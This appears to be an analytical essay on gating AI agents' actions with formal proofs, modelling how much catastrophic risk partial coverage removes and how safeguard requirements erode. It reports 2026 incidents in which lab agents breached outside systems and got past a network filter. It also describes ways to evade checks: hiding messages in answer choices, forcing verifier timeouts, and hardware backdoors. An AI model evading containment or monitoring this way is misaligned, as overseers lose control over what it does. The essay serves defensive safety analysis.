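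Keeping every conversation in full would cover all of these, but it would also store an employee's questions about sick leave or resignation. Most of the decisions need much less. For a spending limit, the gate needs only amounts and times, which it can delete after 30 days if no limit covers a longer period. For an email, it can store the label "payroll" without the salaries. Even this reduced record reveals who has read which confidential files, which is another reason to deny the assistant access to it.

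The salary reports are harder to reconcile with privacy. The second report is dangerous no matter how long after the first it comes, so the gate has to keep a record of the first for as long as the salaries stay secret. Two colleagues could also request one report each and compare them. To prevent that, the gate has to combine the request histories of different employees, and it will sometimes block a harmless request because of an earlier one from someone else.

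Updating a total or a label takes little time compared with running a language model. But the update has to finish before the next action that depends on it, or a fast agent could read the payroll file and send an email before the label appears. If the record is unavailable, the company can let the assistant keep answering questions from ordinary documents. Once the record is back, the gate should treat that session as having read every restricted file it could reach, and hold its emails to outsiders until someone checks them.

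## Judging whether partial coverage lowers catastrophic risk

A gate could save the office assistant's owner a great deal of money without reducing the risk of human extinction, the danger that led Tegmark and Omohundro to propose provable safety. A catastrophe is an event that kills a very large number of people or does damage from which a society can't recover for years, and catastrophic risk is the chance of one in a given period. Operational loss is the everyday cost of mistakes that a company can absorb.

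Average loss and catastrophic risk can change independently. Suppose a company that runs part of an electricity grid makes 200 wrong payments a year and loses £500 on each, or £100,000 in total. It also has a one-in-100,000 chance each year of causing a long blackout that would kill many people and do £10 billion of damage, which also averages £100,000 a year. A gate that stops 95% of the wrong payments cuts the company's average loss almost in half but leaves the blackout just as likely. A gate on grid commands could remove most of the blackout risk, but the company might run it for decades without seeing any benefit in its accounts.

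Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that society could set a "societal risk curve" showing the yearly rate of harmful events it will accept at each size. A good record on small losses is little evidence about the risk of the largest ones.

### The argument in four premises

The case for partial coverage goes roughly as follows:

1. An AI system can cause a catastrophe only through a physical or digital effect.
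2. Those effects pass through a small number of channels.
3. People can put gates on those channels.
4. A proof holds however capable the agent is.

If all four premises are true, requiring proof for a few kinds of action could remove most catastrophic risk, even though nearly everything the agent does remains unproved. Tegmark and Omohundro state the first premise, in nearly these words, that a general AI's computations endanger us only when they lead to harmful actions in the world.

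### Harm that passes through a person

The first premise is true, but the person who produces the final effect may not be the agent's user or anyone the gate can control. An agent that persuades an engineer to disable a safety system produces only text. Tegmark and Omohundro expect advanced AI to manipulate people through persuasion, bribery or blackmail, and they don't want any small group to be able to cause a catastrophe by itself. Their provable contracts therefore put the check inside the dangerous equipment. A DNA synthesiser can then reject a forbidden order whether it comes from an agent, someone the agent has deceived, or a terrorist who has never used AI, whereas a gate on the agent would stop only orders the agent places itself.

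Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, uses misinformation as an example of how hard it is to prove that text is safe. The recipient of a chatbot's answer might post it online, put it in a political speech or email it to anybody, so whoever builds the world model can't tell whose minds it should include. A genuine photograph can also mislead people when shown out of context.

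In her reply, *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Nora Ammann concedes much of this. She doesn't think the approach suits chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal specification of safety. For AI systems that could exploit human psychology, she proposes to block direct interaction with people and release only verified solutions. The system could also be required to prove that its solution is the only correct one. It then couldn't hide a message in its choice between several correct answers, and could convey at most one bit, by giving the solution or declining.

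One commenter replied that this seems to limit such systems to tasks with provably unique solutions, and asked what fraction of economically valuable work those tasks make up. That limit would exclude most of what the office assistant does, since a contract has more than one correct summary.

### How many channels there are

Tegmark and Omohundro support the second premise with the example of a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it, and spreads it with drones. They argue that provable safety checks could stop the plot at five points before the release: the design software, the data centre that runs it, the factory that makes the chips, the DNA synthesiser and the drones.

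This is a good argument for partial coverage, because the plot needs every step to succeed. If five independent checks each stopped only half of all attempts, about 3% would get past all five. But the checks are not independent if the attacker can choose a laboratory, a computer and a drone that have no checks.

Two examples from Tegmark and Omohundro show how easily that could happen with software. After Meta gave academic researchers access to a language model, somebody leaked it within a week. An anonymous hacker turned another open model into "Chaos-GPT", whose stated goal was to destroy humanity. Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that all sufficiently powerful hardware must run only code that comes with a proof of compliance. That would mean controlling computing worldwide, which goes far beyond restricting one company's agent. So the second premise is more plausible for DNA synthesis than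 for general-purpose computers, which criminals can already buy anywhere.

### What a gate can control

The third premise also faces a mathematical objection. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) considers an agent that can run any program on a computer. The paper calls a program dangerous if it behaves exactly like some dangerous program, known or unknown, even if its code is different.

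Their proof uses an agent that runs a harmless program *p* and then, if *p* finishes, a dangerous program *q*. The agent is unsafe exactly when *p* finishes. No algorithm can decide for every program and input whether the program will finish (the halting problem), so none can predict in every case whether such an agent will be unsafe. Limits on memory and running time make prediction possible in principle, but it remains intractable in general. They also show that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together.

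A gate can wait until the agent asks to run *q*, so it doesn't have to predict whether *p* will finish. It must then recognise *q*, which may be disguised, and it is mathematically impossible for a filter to block every dangerous program while allowing every safe one. A gate can still block every dangerous program if it also refuses some safe ones, for example by running only programs that come with a proof. This limit doesn't affect a typed request such as "open circuit breaker 14", which contains no program to recognise, so it is one more reason to give the agent narrow tools instead of a command line.

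Dickson's objection concerns the world model. He argues that predicting exactly how a new virus would affect someone would require simulating the virus and the whole human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Scientists would also need data about the body's initial state, and mapping one millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

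Ammann answers that a model can be sound without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can support a proof if that prediction is true. For viruses, she proposes comparing each protein that the virus encodes with each protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether any pair could let the virus in. She argues that if none could, the virus can't infect a person. Because the test is cautious, it would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies.

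Even this smaller task may not be feasible. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says the DNA proposals require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The cell-entry test also leaves out a route Dickson mentions, in which someone uses gene-editing tools to insert harmful DNA directly into a cell.

Tegmark's co-author Omohundro, commenting on Ammann's reply, describes a much easier task, in which a biosafety board would list safe sequences and the synthesiser would make nothing else. He adds that he and Tegmark never proposed automatically deciding which sequences are safe for humans. Dickson had some reason to think they had, because their 2023 paper describes design software that produces only designs "provably safe for humans". The approved list makes the third premise much more believable for DNA synthesis, but people then have to judge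 the safety of each sequence, and the proof shows only that the machine follows their list.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "guarantee". Dickson points out that self-driving cars, despite heavy investment, don't come with a proof that they won't crash. He says engineers' models of real systems give only estimates of failure, which is much less than the advocates promise. But estimates can still save lives. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later reduced the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. For someone who wants to lower catastrophic risk, an improvement of that size would matter more than whether it counts as a guarantee.

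### Proofs and very capable agents

No system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem from true assumptions in a sound logic. Tegmark and Omohundro also cite Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in all models of a theory has a proof. They infer that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a sufficiently capable AI may find.

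This is a reason to want a proof, but a proof may not be enough, because the theorem covers only what the model includes. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, attackers have hacked formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro describe an attack that hides a capacitor in a chip. A rare instruction gradually charges the capacitor until it opens a back door.

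Dickson doubts that anybody could confirm that a machine is the one in the proof without taking it apart, because it might have back doors or manufacturing defects. Ammann replies that cryptographic methods can tie a proof to a particular system, but accepts that people must also be able to trust the hardware. She also limits the fourth premise, since her proposal is for AI systems that could help cause large-scale harm but are not capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles. She doesn't claim that the proofs would hold for systems beyond that level.

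### A model of the remaining risk

The objections weaken the argument by different amounts, and a simple model shows how they combine. Take the catastrophic risk from a group of agents without a gate as 100%. The share that remains after adding one is:

1 − c·r·v·(1 − d)

- c is the share of the risk that runs through actions a gate could control.
- r is the chance that the gate actually controls such an action, so bypasses and missed classifications lower it.
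- v is the chance that the specification excludes the harm.
- d is the share of the blocked harm that returns by another route.

The gate initially blocks c·r·v of the risk, and a fraction d of that comes back. With c = 0.6, r = 0.9, v = 0.9 and d = 0.2, it removes 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.389 of the risk, so about 61% remains. More optimistic values leave about 12%:

| Case | c | r | v | d | Risk that remains |
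|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate coverage | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 61% |
| High coverage | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 12% |
| Moderate coverage, flawless gate | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 40% |
| High coverage, persistent attacker | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.9 | 91% |

These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real catastrophe. Their use is to show which improvements matter.

Even if r and v are 1 and d is 0, a fraction 1 − c of the risk remains, so with c at 0.6, better proofs cannot bring the remaining risk below 40%. Starting from the first row, a perfect specification would lower the remaining risk only from 61% to 57%, while raising c to 0.8 with the same imperfect specification would lower it to 48%. A builder in this position should try to cover more channels before working on better proofs.

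Dickson gives a real example of such a floor. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used the formal verification tool PropCheck on software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. About half of all Mars missions had failed, and one analysis attributed roughly 20% of the total failure risk to software. Eliminating all of the software risk would therefore lower a 50% failure rate to about 40%, which is still a large benefit for a mission that is expensive to repeat. Similarly, a 40% floor would justify funding other safeguards alongside a gate, but not rejecting the gate.

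The last row of the table matters most for deliberate attacks. If the gate blocks a grid command that an agent mistyped, the harm will probably not return, because the agent was not trying to cause a blackout. An attacker who wants a blackout will try something else. With d at 0.9, a gate that covers 95% of the risk and almost never fails still leaves 91% of the total risk in place. The same gate could therefore be excellent against accidents and nearly useless against a persistent attacker, a difference that a single average for d would hide.

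### Five routes to a catastrophe

The value of c depends heavily on whether the gate controls one agent or the equipment that many people and agents use:

| Route | Gate on the agent | Gate on the equipment or service |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong command to an electricity grid | Blocks commands that the grid model shows to be unsafe | Does the same for every agent and employee |
| Theft of funds | Protects only accounts behind the gate | A bank can limit transfers whoever requests them |
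| Dangerous biological advice | Does nothing, because the advice is text | A synthesiser can refuse sequences that nobody has approved |
| Persuading a person to act | Does nothing | Can block the person's action |
| An agent running elsewhere without a gate | Does nothing | Works only if the agent needs gated equipment |

The grid command is the best case for the scheme. Ammann names electricity grids among the most suitable uses because scientists understand them well. If an agent asks to disconnect a line for maintenance, the specification can require every other line to stay below its rated load afterwards, and the gate can calculate the new flows from current measurements. Dalrymple and colleagues think attacks on the computers that run critical infrastructure may be one of the biggest sources of catastrophic risk today. Checking grid commands wouldn't stop an intruder who gets into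 the control system through a software flaw, so they also propose replacing old infrastructure software with verified versions.

Refusing a grid command can also be dangerous, such as when a damaged line needs disconnecting during a storm. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), which analyses an AI predictor behind a guardrail, notes that choosing the right threshold requires separate analysis when abstaining is itself risky. The gate on a grid needs a safe default action to fall back on, like a robot's backup controller.

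Theft is rarely catastrophic by itself, but it can fund a catastrophe. In the bioterrorism plot, the group needs money to hire a laboratory. The office assistant's gate could stop the assistant from sending the company's money to such a group, in one payment or in many small ones, but not from breaking into a stranger's bank account over an ungated network connection.

Biological advice shows why the two columns differ. The assistant could describe a dangerous procedure without making any tool call that needs a proof. A filter on its answers might catch this, but it would be judging the meaning of text, and its verdict wouldn't be a proof. Requiring a proof before a DNA synthesiser runs would still protect against the part of a plan that needs new DNA, but not against a plan that uses material somebody already has.

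The last route limits what any one company can achieve. If 1,000 companies gate their agents and one criminal runs a copy without a gate, the 1,000 gates don't reduce the risk from the criminal's copy. A company's gate mainly lowers the risk from its own agents, so lowering the risk from everyone else's requires gates on equipment those agents can't do without.

### The laboratory incidents of 2026

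In 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic reached systems outside their test environments. OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. In September, OpenAI reported that an agent in training had got past a filter on internet address lookups and sent a query to an outside chatbot.

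All of these effects travelled over a network, a channel that a gate can control. The necessary rule, that the agent may connect only to machines on the test's list, is also easy to write. Unlike a rule against "hacking", it doesn't require anyone to interpret what the agent is doing. So the incidents belong to the share of risk that c measures, and a gate that enforced this rule on every connection, including address lookups, should have blocked them.

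The difficulty was r, the chance that the gate really controls the channel. A cybersecurity test needs agents that can write and run programs, so narrow typed tools would defeat its purpose. The control therefore has to be at the edge of the test network, where a configuration error removes it. The incidents also happened during testing and training, so a company that put a gate only on its finished products would have missed them all.

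We can't estimate r from these cases, because outsiders don't know how many similar runs stayed contained. But the incidents happened at laboratories with unusual expertise and strong reasons to keep their agents isolated, so a value of 0.99 is hard to assume without evidence. None of the incidents was a catastrophe, but an agent that reaches an outside system by mistake has used the same channel that a much more harmful agent would need.

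### Gates that limit the probability of harm

A proof gate can't cover actions that nobody can specify. Another kind of gate estimates how likely an action is to do harm and blocks it if the estimate exceeds a threshold. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes this role for a "Scientist AI", a system that explains the world and makes predictions but doesn't pursue goals. It would assess another AI's proposed actions and answers, so it could cover biological advice as well as grid commands.

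Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, show how such a gate could be cautious even when it is unsure which theory of the world is right. It starts with a set of theories and gives each a prior probability. As data *Z* arrives, it updates these to posterior probabilities. Let *i\** be the true theory and δ a small number, such as 0.05. Under their assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following is true at every step:

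P(*i\** | *Z*) ≥ δ·P(*i\**)

With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. The gate can therefore discard every theory whose posterior falls below δ times its own prior, and use the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory predicts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is among those that remain, so the true probability of harm is no higher than that figure.

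Suppose δ is 0.05 and the true theory had a prior of at least 1%, so the cut-off is 0.05%. If a theory with a posterior of 0.1% predicts a 50% chance that a grid command causes a blackout, the gate must use 50% as its estimate of the risk, even if every other theory predicts no harm. Averaging the theories' predictions, weighted by their posteriors, would give 0.05%. A gate with a 1% threshold would therefore block the command under the cautious rule but allow it under the average. If more data pushed that theory below the cut-off, the cautious gate could allow the command too.

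The result depends on the true theory being in the set and on knowing a lower limit for its prior. If every theory leaves out the same fact, the bound can fail. A real system would also have to approximate these calculations, which adds error.

In the simple model of remaining risk, a probability gate can raise c while lowering v. A gate with c at 0.9 that excluded only 60% of the harm would match the moderate case, because 0.9 × 0.6 equals 0.6 × 0.9. This favours using proofs for payments and grid commands, and probability estimates for actions that nobody can specify. A low estimate shouldn't release an action that failed its proof, because the combined guarantee would then be only as good as the estimate.

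Limiting the risk of each action does not by itself limit the total risk. If 1,000 agents each take 500 actions a day, and every action has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a day is about 39%. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* therefore uses two thresholds, one for releasing each prediction and one for the remaining risk over the whole deployment. Someone assessing a probability gate should ask for the deployment-wide threshold.

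### False confidence

A proof requirement could also raise the total risk if it makes people less careful. They might give the agent more authority, run more copies, or remove protections that now look unnecessary. The moderate gate in the model leaves 61% of the original risk, so if risk grows in proportion to use, an increase in use of about 64% would cancel the gate's benefit. With the high-coverage values, use would have to grow almost ninefold.

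The evidence that owners of AI agents would become careless after adding a proof requirement is indirect. The Therac-25's makers relied on software in place of hardware interlocks, with fatal results, but they had no formal proof. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars as they get used to them, which could invalidate an earlier safety assessment. Nobody seems to have measured the effect in owners of AI agents. An experiment could give two groups the same agent, tell one that a proof protects its payments, and compare how much authority each group grants the agent over actions the proof doesn't cover.

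Some people who know the field well object to the word "guaranteed." One commenter on Ammann's reply, who works on the approach, describes it as adding slices of Swiss cheese, each with its own holes, and says that "guaranteed" is therefore the wrong name. Another, who attended the workshop where researchers drafted the 2024 paper, supports monitoring agents as they run but thinks it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. Monitoring would still be useful even with a proof, because a monitor can detect that the world model is wrong, which the proof can't. But a manager who hears "guaranteed safe" might reason the same way as the second critic and cut the monitoring budget.

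The owner can make this mistake less likely by stating exactly what the proof covers. "No payment above the limit leaves these accounts without a matching order, if the records are correct" is much harder to misread than "provably safe agent". The certificate should also list the routes with no gate. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system only for a fixed period, after which it stops or switches to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. At each renewal, the owner could check whether the agent has gained tools, permissions or copies since the last one.

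## Keeping the requirement in force under cost and competition

The office assistant's owner pays for the proof requirement every month but rarely sees the benefit, because the losses it prevents never appear in the accounts. Suppose the requirement costs £60,000 a year and removes a 5% yearly chance of a £2 million loss. It prevents an average of £100,000 in losses a year, so it is worth having. But if he dropped it, he would have a 77% chance of going five years without the loss and saving £300,000. A manager who weakens the requirement will therefore probably look right for as long as he holds the job.

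### What the requirement costs

Writing specifications takes skilled labour, which language models have only partly replaced. For Soteria, He and colleagues had a model draft the rules and the conditions on each tool. People then checked the drafts, added missing rules, and went through the policy clause by clause to confirm that every enforceable rule about changing data had a specification. The same specifications can serve every task in the domain, but somebody has to repeat the check whenever the policy or a tool changes.

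The delay that enforcement adds is poorly documented. Dantas and colleagues compared six enforcement systems and found that five didn't quantify their overhead. None of the studies in their review reported how much longer a whole task took. *VIGIL* (2026), which uses a solver to check agents' actions, averaged 4.38 seconds per recorded run. One call to a language model for translation took 92.5% of that time, and the check took 0.27 seconds. Storing the translation for reuse would remove most of the delay.

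Checking an agent's actions can add little to its computing cost. *PolicyGuard* (2026) had a second language model check an airline agent's changes to data, which raised the cost of a 50-task run by $0.35 to $0.80, or 7% to 21% depending on the model. Other checks cost more. Sah and colleagues' checked agents made 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls as unchecked ones. OpenAI estimates that its internal monitoring adds 20% to the computing it monitors, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). An agent that needs several attempts to write a proof could cost more still.

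Refused work is probably a bigger drawback, judging by how many legitimate tasks went unfinished when LeanGuard had no way to approve changes. Checks don't have to reduce the amount of work completed, since the fixed checks in *Reason Less, Verify More* raised task success. An owner who wants to defend the requirement should therefore record the tasks the gate helped complete as well as the ones it stopped.

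Nobody seems to have measured how many customers a supplier loses to a less strict rival. The closest evidence concerns interruptions to an agent's work. In Claude Code, auto mode's classifier has replaced permission prompts as the default, and *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions. The article promotes Anthropic's product, but the figure suggests how attractive a rival with fewer checks could be.

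### How the requirement weakens without being repealed

A company can keep the sentence "every payment above the limit needs a proof" in its policy while fewer and fewer payments have one. Each form of erosion leaves a sign in the gate's records:

| What weakens | How it might happen | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Exemptions | Utility bills become exempt, then all regular suppliers | More money above the limit leaves without a proof |
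| Tiers | Somebody relabels a production server as "internal" | Nearly all tier changes are downward |
| Overrides | The same two managers approve one every morning | Approvals take seconds, and the stated reasons repeat |
| Standing permissions | A one-day permission for a script never expires | Old rules that nobody has reviewed, or rules that allow thousands of different actions |
| Timeouts | The verifier lets an action through if it runs out of time | Approved actions with no stored proof |

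To check whether the requirement is still being applied as intended, the owner can keep a copy of the original rules and run them each quarter on the latest actions. Suppose the original rules would have required proofs for 400 actions, but only 260 of those have a stored proof that passes the checker. The requirement then covers 65% of what it would have covered under the original rules. This percentage is a better measure than the total number of proofs, which can stay the same while the assistant's workload doubles. Some of the 140 exceptions may be sensible, but somebody who doesn't benefit from them should review the reasons.

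Allowing actions on timeout is especially dangerous because an agent under an attacker's control can write a needlessly complicated plan whose check times out every time. An owner who sees 3% of ordinary checks time out may therefore underestimate how many actions can escape verification.

When Soteria's planner runs out of attempts, it goes ahead with the best partly verified plan. A separate monitor limits the risk by blocking any call that breaks a rule, but a company that copied the planner without the monitor would lose that protection. OpenAI's internal monitoring has a safer default. Help Net Security reports that staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

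Standing permissions often fail because they are too broad. In Yan's simulated day, three of the four categories of action contained both necessary and overreaching actions, so allowing everything in one of those categories would have let overreaching actions through, and forbidding everything in it would have blocked necessary ones. A standing permission should therefore name a payee, a maximum amount and an expiry date, not a category such as "payments".

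### How users of Claude Code dropped their checks

The best data on people abandoning a safeguard comes from Claude Code's permission prompts, which ask for a person's consent and involve no proof. In 2026, users approved 97% of them. Anthropic reports that, as of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let shell commands run without a prompt, including 5% who allowed every shell command and another 43% who allowed any code in a language such as Python, which can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

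Experienced users more often let an agent act without approving each step. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent slightly more often, in about 9% of work steps, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic infers that they had switched from approving each step to stepping in when something went wrong. But people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start.

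Anthropic argues that automated checks are safer than users approving actions out of habit. Its experiment with 1,053 testers supports this, as does a comparison of real sessions that its safety system had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect differences between the users who chose each one.

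Another explanation is that friction drove the change. Vorwerck writes that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving company, "hated babysitting approval prompts", and that one of them had started building his own automatic approver before Anthropic released auto mode. Salerno and colleagues surveyed 107 practitioners, of whom 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time and 20.6% said they approved them by default. One interviewee said that clicking every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

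Both explanations can be true of auto mode, because people may adopt a safer check to save time. But Anthropic's argument doesn't cover sessions that bypass the checks, because nothing replaces the prompt in them. Friction explains those sessions much better. A 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, since most requests were probably safe.

A proof requirement may last longer than these prompts did, because users notice it only when a proof is slow or the gate blocks an action. The figures apply better to the human approvals and overrides around the gate, which depend on the same kind of click.

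### When a strict rule drives people to ungated tools

A strict requirement can lower safety if people respond by using a tool without a gate. Anthropic reports that Gusto, a software company, adopted auto mode because permission prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely.

Suppose a strict gate removes 90% of the risk from the work that passes through it, and a lenient gate removes 60%. If everyone uses the lenient gate, 40% of the risk remains. If the strict gate drives a share x of the work to ungated tools, the remaining risk is:

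0.1(1 − x) + x

This exceeds 40% once x is more than a third. If the lenient gate removed 80% of the risk instead, the strict gate would be worse once it drove away more than about 11% of the work. So the objection is strongest against a rule that adds a lot of friction for a small gain in safety.

The pressure to drop the proof requirement is weaker when people can't avoid the gate. An employee can write code with another assistant on her own laptop, but she can't pay from the company's account if only the gate holds the bank credential. Requiring proof for only a few kinds of action also gives people less reason to look for alternatives.

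Users accept some extra work when they can see what is at stake. Vorwerck describes a Gusto engineer who leaves auto mode and checks every call by hand when working on production infrastructure. The Nuro engineer reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. This is encouraging for a selective requirement, although three customers chosen for a company's own article aren't a representative sample.

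### What voluntary commitments are worth

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. Version 3.0 removed that pledge. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the new policy's argument that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic's chief science officer said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company promised to publish safety roadmaps and risk reports instead.

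A company could drop a proof requirement for the same reason. The argument has some force when the danger comes from everybody's AI, because one company's restraint may hardly change the total risk. It is much weaker for the assistant's payments, because a rival's carelessness doesn't make it safer for the owner to risk his own company's money.

Breaking a commitment can also damage trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that people had relied on Anthropic's promises and that abandoning them made future trust and coordination harder, but he credits the company with announcing the change in advance. The owner could make it harder to weaken the proof requirement quietly by promising customers 30 days' notice before removing any action from the proof tier.

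Companies sometimes accept large costs without being forced to. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Help Net Security reports that the stricter standards caused significant costs and delays. A second pause in September lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. On 28 September, the same day Anthropic launched a competing model, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

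On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Nine months after dropping its pledge, Anthropic had accepted a related restriction on releases, though not on training.

These decisions show that competitive pressure doesn't always determine what a company does. But OpenAI's decisions followed publicised incidents and came amid political and legal pressure, so they are weak evidence of how a company acts without outside scrutiny. They were also single decisions by senior managers. A proof requirement has to be upheld in thousands of small decisions by people with deadlines, and outsiders would notice few of them.

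In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue for safety, but he calls a commercial race to the bottom "very real" and doesn't rely on voluntary restraint alone. He proposes legislation on risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and the pace of development. These proposals concern AI developers and their models, not proofs for an agent's individual actions.

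### Who could enforce the requirement from outside

Several outsiders could make the requirement harder to abandon:

| Source of pressure | What it could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Liability law | Make the company pay for harm from unproved actions | Acts after the harm, and the company may be unable to pay |
| Insurers | Refuse cover, or charge more, if the gate is off | Have little data on rare losses |
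| Payment networks and cloud providers | Reject requests that arrive without a valid proof | May lose customers to providers that don't |
| Auditors | Find exemptions and overrides before they cause harm | See only what their access allows |
| EU law | Impose duties that a rival must also meet | Covers only certain systems and allows other safeguards |
| Large customers | Put the requirement in their contracts | May prefer fewer restrictions |

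So far, neither European payment rules nor the cloud platform Railway appears to require a formal proof before an AI agent acts. The payment rules require authentication, with exemptions for small payments. Railway keeps deleted volumes recoverable for 48 hours, whether or not anyone has proved the deletion safe.

The EU's AI Act requires risk management, logging, human oversight and robustness for high-risk systems. A company could try to meet these duties with human approval instead of proofs, and an ordinary office assistant may not count as high-risk. *Technical Enforcement of the EU AI Act and Global AI Laws* (Das, 2026) proposes that critical systems hold each consequential action until a separate component has validated it, and refuse it if validation fails. This proposal is one inventor's draft, not a standard or a legal duty. It mostly describes policy evaluation, which checks concrete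 requests against rules, and it would exempt low-consequence uses.

Audits, the approach associated with Illinois's SB 315, could detect a weakening of the requirement that a company has stopped noticing. In a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). An audit of the assistant's gate should therefore include a follow-up test of any fixes.

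Courts could also intervene before any harm occurs. Florida's attorney general has asked for an injunction to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without external safety verification, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. The injunction would require an outside assessment of a model, not a machine-checked proof for each of its actions.

Procurement can strengthen or weaken safeguards. In February 2026, the US defence secretary gave Anthropic a deadline to allow unrestricted military use of its technology or risk losing a government contract worth up to $200 million, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government*. The dispute was about limits on use, not the pause pledge that Anthropic dropped the same week, but it shows that a large customer may pay for fewer safeguards.

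The bank is best placed to enforce the requirement for the assistant's payments, because every payment has to go through it. The owner could register the gate as a mandatory second approver, so that the bank rejects any payment above the limit that lacks the gate's signature. The bank would only need to check the signature, not understand the proofs. A manager who wanted to switch the gate off would have to ask the bank to change the account's approval rules, and the bank could require the whole board to agree.
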